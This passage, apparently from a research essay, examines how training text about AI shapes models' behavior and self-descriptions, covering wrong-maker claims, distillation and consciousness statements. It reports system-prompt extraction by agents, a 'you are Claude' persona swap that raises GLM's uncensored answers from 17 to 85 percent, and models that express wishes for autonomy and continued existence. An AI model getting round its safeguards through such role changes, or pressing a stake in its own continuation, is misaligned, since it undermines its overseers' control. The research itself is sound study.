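Tice and colleagues also tried generally positive documents, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and loyal AI companion. Even in large numbers, these stories reduced misaligned choices much less than the targeted documents did. Stories did work for Anthropic, but those showed AIs acting on Claude's principles, and some narrated the AI's reasoning.

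*Story Imprinting* (2026) offers another reason to expect little effect on behavior. It trained models on stories about human characters and found that the assistant picked up traits more often from characters who resembled it. A market forecast has no such character, and an advertisement for a chatbot does describe an assistant but rarely shows it in a moral dilemma.

Market reports could still affect a model's estimates of what AI can do, how fast it is spreading or how much AI jobs pay. The experiment didn't measure these estimates.

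### An experiment on promotional text alone

To isolate the effect of promotion, researchers would have to keep the total amount of text about AI the same. They could start with a recent corpus, use labels like those of Idahl and colleagues to find promotional documents about AI, and train four versions of a model:

- one on the unchanged corpus;
- one with the promotional AI documents replaced by news, research and manuals about AI in the same industries;
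- one with an equal amount of promotional text about other products replaced by ordinary text about those products;
- one with ten times the usual amount of promotional text about AI.

If the first two versions gave different answers, the promotional text would be the cause, not the amount of text about AI. The third version would show whether sales language on any subject has a similar effect. The fourth would help because the natural amount of promotion may be too small to measurably affect a small model.

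The tests should include both the multiple-choice scenarios and questions about AI's abilities. The salary and degree questions of Trabelsi and colleagues would be suitable, with the salaries employers actually offered as the benchmark. Small models may be poor at estimating numbers, so it would help to compare the probabilities they assign to several possible answers. The researchers should run the tests before and after post-training, because some of the differences between Tice and colleagues' models reversed after post-training.

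Each version would need several training runs to show how much the results vary by chance. At $35,000 per run, three runs of each version would cost $420,000. A much cheaper pilot could take one existing model and add promotional text only in a final billion tokens of training, less than 0.2 percent of the tokens in a full run. Late documents had unusually strong effects in the original experiment, so the pilot would probably exaggerate the influence of promotional web text. But if the concentrated promotional text didn't change the model's answers, the full experiment might not be worth the money.

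## Models' statements about their own nature

Text about AI might also influence how models describe themselves. Wrong statements about who made a model are the easiest to study, because the right answer is known. Claims about abilities take more work to check, and there is no accepted test for consciousness.

### How a model learns what it is

The text about chatbots used to pretrain a new language model mostly describes other chatbots, because people wrote nearly all of it before the model existed. Text about Paris, by comparison, describes the same city that users will ask about. Reviews and forum posts about a model appear after its release, in time to train its successors. The essay *LLMs roleplay characters* points out that the first proper chatbot had no training data about the character it was supposed to play. Newer models are trained on plenty of text about AI assistants, but it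 is about ChatGPT and other existing products.

A base model, which has only been through pretraining, has no settled identity and continues a text in the voice of whoever seems to be writing. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes the Assistant before post-training as "pure roleplay".

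Developers can supply the missing facts during post-training, with example conversations in which the assistant gives the right name and maker. They can also put the facts in a system prompt, which the model receives before the user's first message.

A model may identify its family but not its version if no system prompt states it. A user on Google's developer forum reported selecting Claude Opus in a coding tool, but the model identified itself as a version of Claude Sonnet (*Claude Opus shows as "Claude Sonnet 4" when asked about model identity*). According to one reply, Anthropic's own system prompt would state the version and the coding tool's didn't. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four models that reason before answering gave the right family in 314 of 320 trials, but none gave its exact name.

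System prompts can also supply a false identity. In *The Aria Test*, most models given the sentence "You are Aria" introduced themselves as Aria, although Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 still named their real developers. The name a chatbot uses for itself in a finished product may therefore reflect only its system prompt.

### How often models name the wrong maker

In 2023, users noticed that Spark, a chatbot from the Chinese company iFlytek, seemed to say that OpenAI had developed it. Google's Bard claimed in Chinese to be a Baidu product. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang et al., 2024) was the first systematic study of such mistakes. The researchers asked each model up to 77 questions and stopped at the first wrong answer. By then, Spark gave the same correct reply to every question about its identity, so developers can evidently train models not to make this mistake.

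Later studies used other methods. *Just Ask* (2026) recorded false claims while AI agents tried to extract models' hidden system prompts. *Some models don't identify with their official name*, from March 2026, describes a survey that used plain questions such as "What is your name?" and no system prompt. The survey excluded 25 models because every available host added hidden instructions. A larger survey from August, *Who do LLMs self-identify as*, used short questions in eight languages.

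| Study | Models tested | Answers per model | Models with at least one false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Zhuang and colleagues | 27 | Up to 77 | 7 (26%) |
| *Just Ask* | 41 | Not comparable | 11 (27%) |
| *Some models don't identify with their official name* | 102 | 56 | 36 or 38, as the post gives both (35% or 37%) |
| *Who do LLMs self-identify as* | 190 | 320 | About 60% |

The rising percentages don't show that the problem is getting worse. If a model gives a wrong name with probability $r$ each time, independently, the chance of at least one wrong name in $n$ answers is

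$$1-(1-r)^n.$$

A model that gives a wrong name in three of every thousand answers has a 15 percent chance of doing so at least once in 56 answers, and a 62 percent chance in 320. In the August survey, the median model gave a wrong name in less than 1 percent of its answers, but the rate across all answers was about 8 percent, so a minority of models must have made most of the mistakes.

Indirect questions can produce much higher rates. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) asked 16 models questions such as how a museum label 50 years from now would name their developer, with up to three follow-up questions. The models made direct false claims in 0 to 82 percent of conversations, depending on the model. Some of the prompts invite the model to make up a story, and another model judged all the answers, so these aren't everyday error rates. The rate fell from 61 to 11 percent between two versions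 of Moonshot AI's Kimi, and from 74 to 14 percent between two versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Krishna and Jain suggest, but didn't test, that the developers trained the newer versions more thoroughly on their identity.

### Web text, copying or guessing

Neowin's *DeepSeek V3 has a problem* reports that DeepSeek V3, when asked what model it was, answered "ChatGPT, based on the GPT-4 architecture". The model might have learned this from web pages that contain ChatGPT's answers or discuss ChatGPT. DeepSeek might have deliberately trained it on ChatGPT's answers, a form of distillation. Or the model might have had no information about itself and guessed the most famous chatbot.

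DeepSeek's own account supports the explanation that its model picked up the wrong name from web text. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company says that it pretrained V3 only on ordinary web pages and e-books, and that some of the pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models. That statement doesn't cover V3's post-training, which could also have taught it the wrong name. xAI gave a similar explanation in 2023, when its chatbot Grok cited OpenAI's policy in refusing a request. "The web is full of ChatGPT outputs," an xAI researcher said, according to The Hindu. Both companies had a reason to prefer this explanation to one that involves copying a competitor.

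Mistakes that occur only in some languages are better evidence. In the August survey, Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong names only in Chinese, and some Claude models gave their name as Qwen or DeepSeek. Anthropic has little obvious reason to train Claude on those models' answers, whereas Chinese web text about assistants probably mentions those models often. Qwen2.5 models made no such mistakes in Chinese but many in Korean, Russian and Spanish, perhaps because Alibaba's identity training was mostly in Chinese.

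The same survey asked models leading questions such as "Are you Claude?" The models answered yes most often for Qwen, followed by Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek, and almost never for Llama or Mistral. Llama has had plenty of press coverage, so coverage alone doesn't seem to determine which names a model will accept.

A model that guesses its name should give a variety of names, and some models do. Perceptron Mk1 gave a wrong name in 88 percent of its answers, using more than a dozen identities. By contrast, at least 95 percent of the wrong names from three Kimi K2 models were Claude. A consistent wrong name suggests that the model learned it somewhere, but doesn't show whether it came from the web or from distillation. Guesses also have to draw on something the model learned, so the guessing and web-text explanations partly overlap.

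Kimi's developer, Moonshot, has also been directly accused of distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. If accurate, this is much stronger evidence than the models' statements about themselves, though it comes from a competitor. *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that in July a Trump administration official accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 for its new Kimi K3. Researchers replied that evidence was lacking, according to *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026).

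Some studies assume that a model that gives the wrong name for itself was distilled from another model. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) tested eight models for such errors, using prompts designed to break through their identity training. But web text could cause the same errors. A correct name is also weak evidence against distillation, because a developer can clean the data before training on it. Lambert (2026) describes pipelines that remove phrases such as "as an AI model built by" from training text.

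Li, Zhuang and colleagues tried to settle the question by measuring how often each model used nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. They found clear differences between the models that misidentified themselves and the models they named, and concluded that the mistakes were hallucinations. The comparison is reasonable evidence that these models weren't renamed copies. It doesn't rule out distillation, because a model trained partly on ChatGPT's answers could still use parts of speech in different proportions.

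*Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, from July 2026, reported that Kimi K3 said it was Claude in four of ten runs with no system prompt. Three days later it no longer did, probably because Moonshot had changed something on its servers. The researchers also told K3 and GLM 5.2, another Chinese model, "You are Claude", and checked their responses for four hand-picked features of style. The table gives the percentage of responses that contained each feature.

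| Model | Openings like "I want to be direct with you" | "Genuinely" | "I appreciate" | Em dash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88 | 92 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 37 | 0 | 92 |
| GLM | 12 | 28 | 11 | 54 |
| GLM told it is Claude | 42 | 69 | 61 | 93 |
| Kimi K3 | 11 | 56 | 21 | 95 |
| Kimi K3 told it is Claude | 11 | 48 | 23 | 92 |

GLM imitated Claude when told to, but it used "I appreciate" and em dashes far more than Sonnet did. It seems to have learned an exaggerated version of Claude's style, which could have come from web text about Claude or from other Claude models' answers. Kimi sometimes called itself Claude but didn't write much like it. Its style hardly changed, and its punctuation was closer to GPT-5.2's.

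The post also summarizes tests by Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the beginning of K3's answers and let the model continue. K3 then identified itself with dated version codes such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101". According to the post, real Claude models never do this, but the user on Google's forum quoted a Claude model that did. Developers put these codes in software that calls Claude, so K3 could have learned them from public code.

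A more objective test of copying would avoid questions about identity. *Forty Questions* (2026) asks for single words, such as a color or a fruit. Most models give the same popular answers, but each also tends to repeat certain unusual ones. Forty answers were enough to pick out the right one of 94 models 92.5 percent of the time. If two companies' models had the same unusual answers, one might well derive from the other. Even then, the match might not show whether the later model's developer copied the answers deliberately or collected them from the web.

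Searching the training data would be better still. Olmo's chat models are good candidates because the Allen Institute publishes their data, and because they consistently name ChatGPT when they get their identity wrong. Researchers could look for conversations in which an assistant says it is ChatGPT, remove them from the pretraining data of one model and the post-training data of another, and see which model stops making the mistake.

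### Statements about abilities and limits

A model's description of its limits can depend on the name it is given. In the July experiment, models told they were a different model also changed their stated knowledge cutoff, the date when their training data ends. Their real cutoffs hadn't changed, so they were apparently repeating what they had learned about the other model.

The assigned name sometimes changed how a model behaved. GLM gave uncensored answers to 17 percent of sensitive questions about China by default, and to 85 percent when told it was Claude. Telling it that its developer was a Western laboratory had a similar effect, so the change wasn't specific to Claude. Qwen3 gave no uncensored answers under any name. A new self-description can therefore bring out behavior that a model has already learned, but it doesn't always.

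No study seems to have tied models' statements about their makers, abilities or consciousness specifically to promotional text. The link is plausible for abilities, since advertisements for AI products mostly describe what the products can do. Li, Zhuang and colleagues list the vague answer "I am a state-of-the-art AI system designed for various tasks" among possible mistakes. A model could learn such a sentence from product pages, but its developer could just as easily have written it for post-training, so the wording alone doesn't reveal the source.

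Sorting whole documents into promotional and other text wouldn't fully separate the two influences either. Li, Zhuang and colleagues' paper, for example, repeats a forecast that the market for language models will grow from $4.35 billion in 2023 to $35.43 billion by 2030.

### Statements about consciousness

Web text gives a base model many examples of conscious writers. A reader commenting on *Claude and performative uncertainty* points out that everyone who used language before AI attributed consciousness to themselves, and that language models imitate them. If a base model writes "I felt cold this morning", it is continuing the kind of text a person would write, not reporting on itself.

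Post-training can replace what a model learned about itself from web text with whatever the developer prefers. *LLMs roleplay characters* notes that some assistants may be supposed to say they have no feelings. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*, Anthropic's constitution for Claude leaves open whether Claude has "some kind of consciousness or moral status". Two models trained on much the same web pages could therefore give different answers about their own nature.

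Anthropic has traced some of Claude's answers back to training data. *Is Claude's genuine uncertainty performative?* quotes the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that often said things like "I genuinely don't know what I am". Anthropic considered this hedging excessive. It used influence functions, which estimate how much each training document contributed to an answer. The documents this identified were often about Claude's character, particularly about uncertainty over model consciousness. The estimates are approximate, but they suggest that the habit came largely from text Anthropic had chosen rather than from the web at large.

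Web text may still influence what else a model says once it claims to be conscious. *Consciousness Cluster* describes models that researchers trained to say they were conscious, and that then also expressed wishes for autonomy, privacy and continued existence. One reader argued that these wishes follow from the claim to be conscious. If so, this training supplied the claim, and the models had probably already learned to associate it with such wishes from what people have written about conscious beings.

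None of this shows whether any model is conscious. sphelps argues in *Can Anthropic's Models Reason Anthropically* that asking a model whether it is conscious is uninformative, partly because its training data includes most of the philosophy of mind. A model's claim is evidence only if the model would be less likely to make it when it is false. A model trained to deny being conscious, or to express uncertainty about it, would probably do so whether or not it was conscious.
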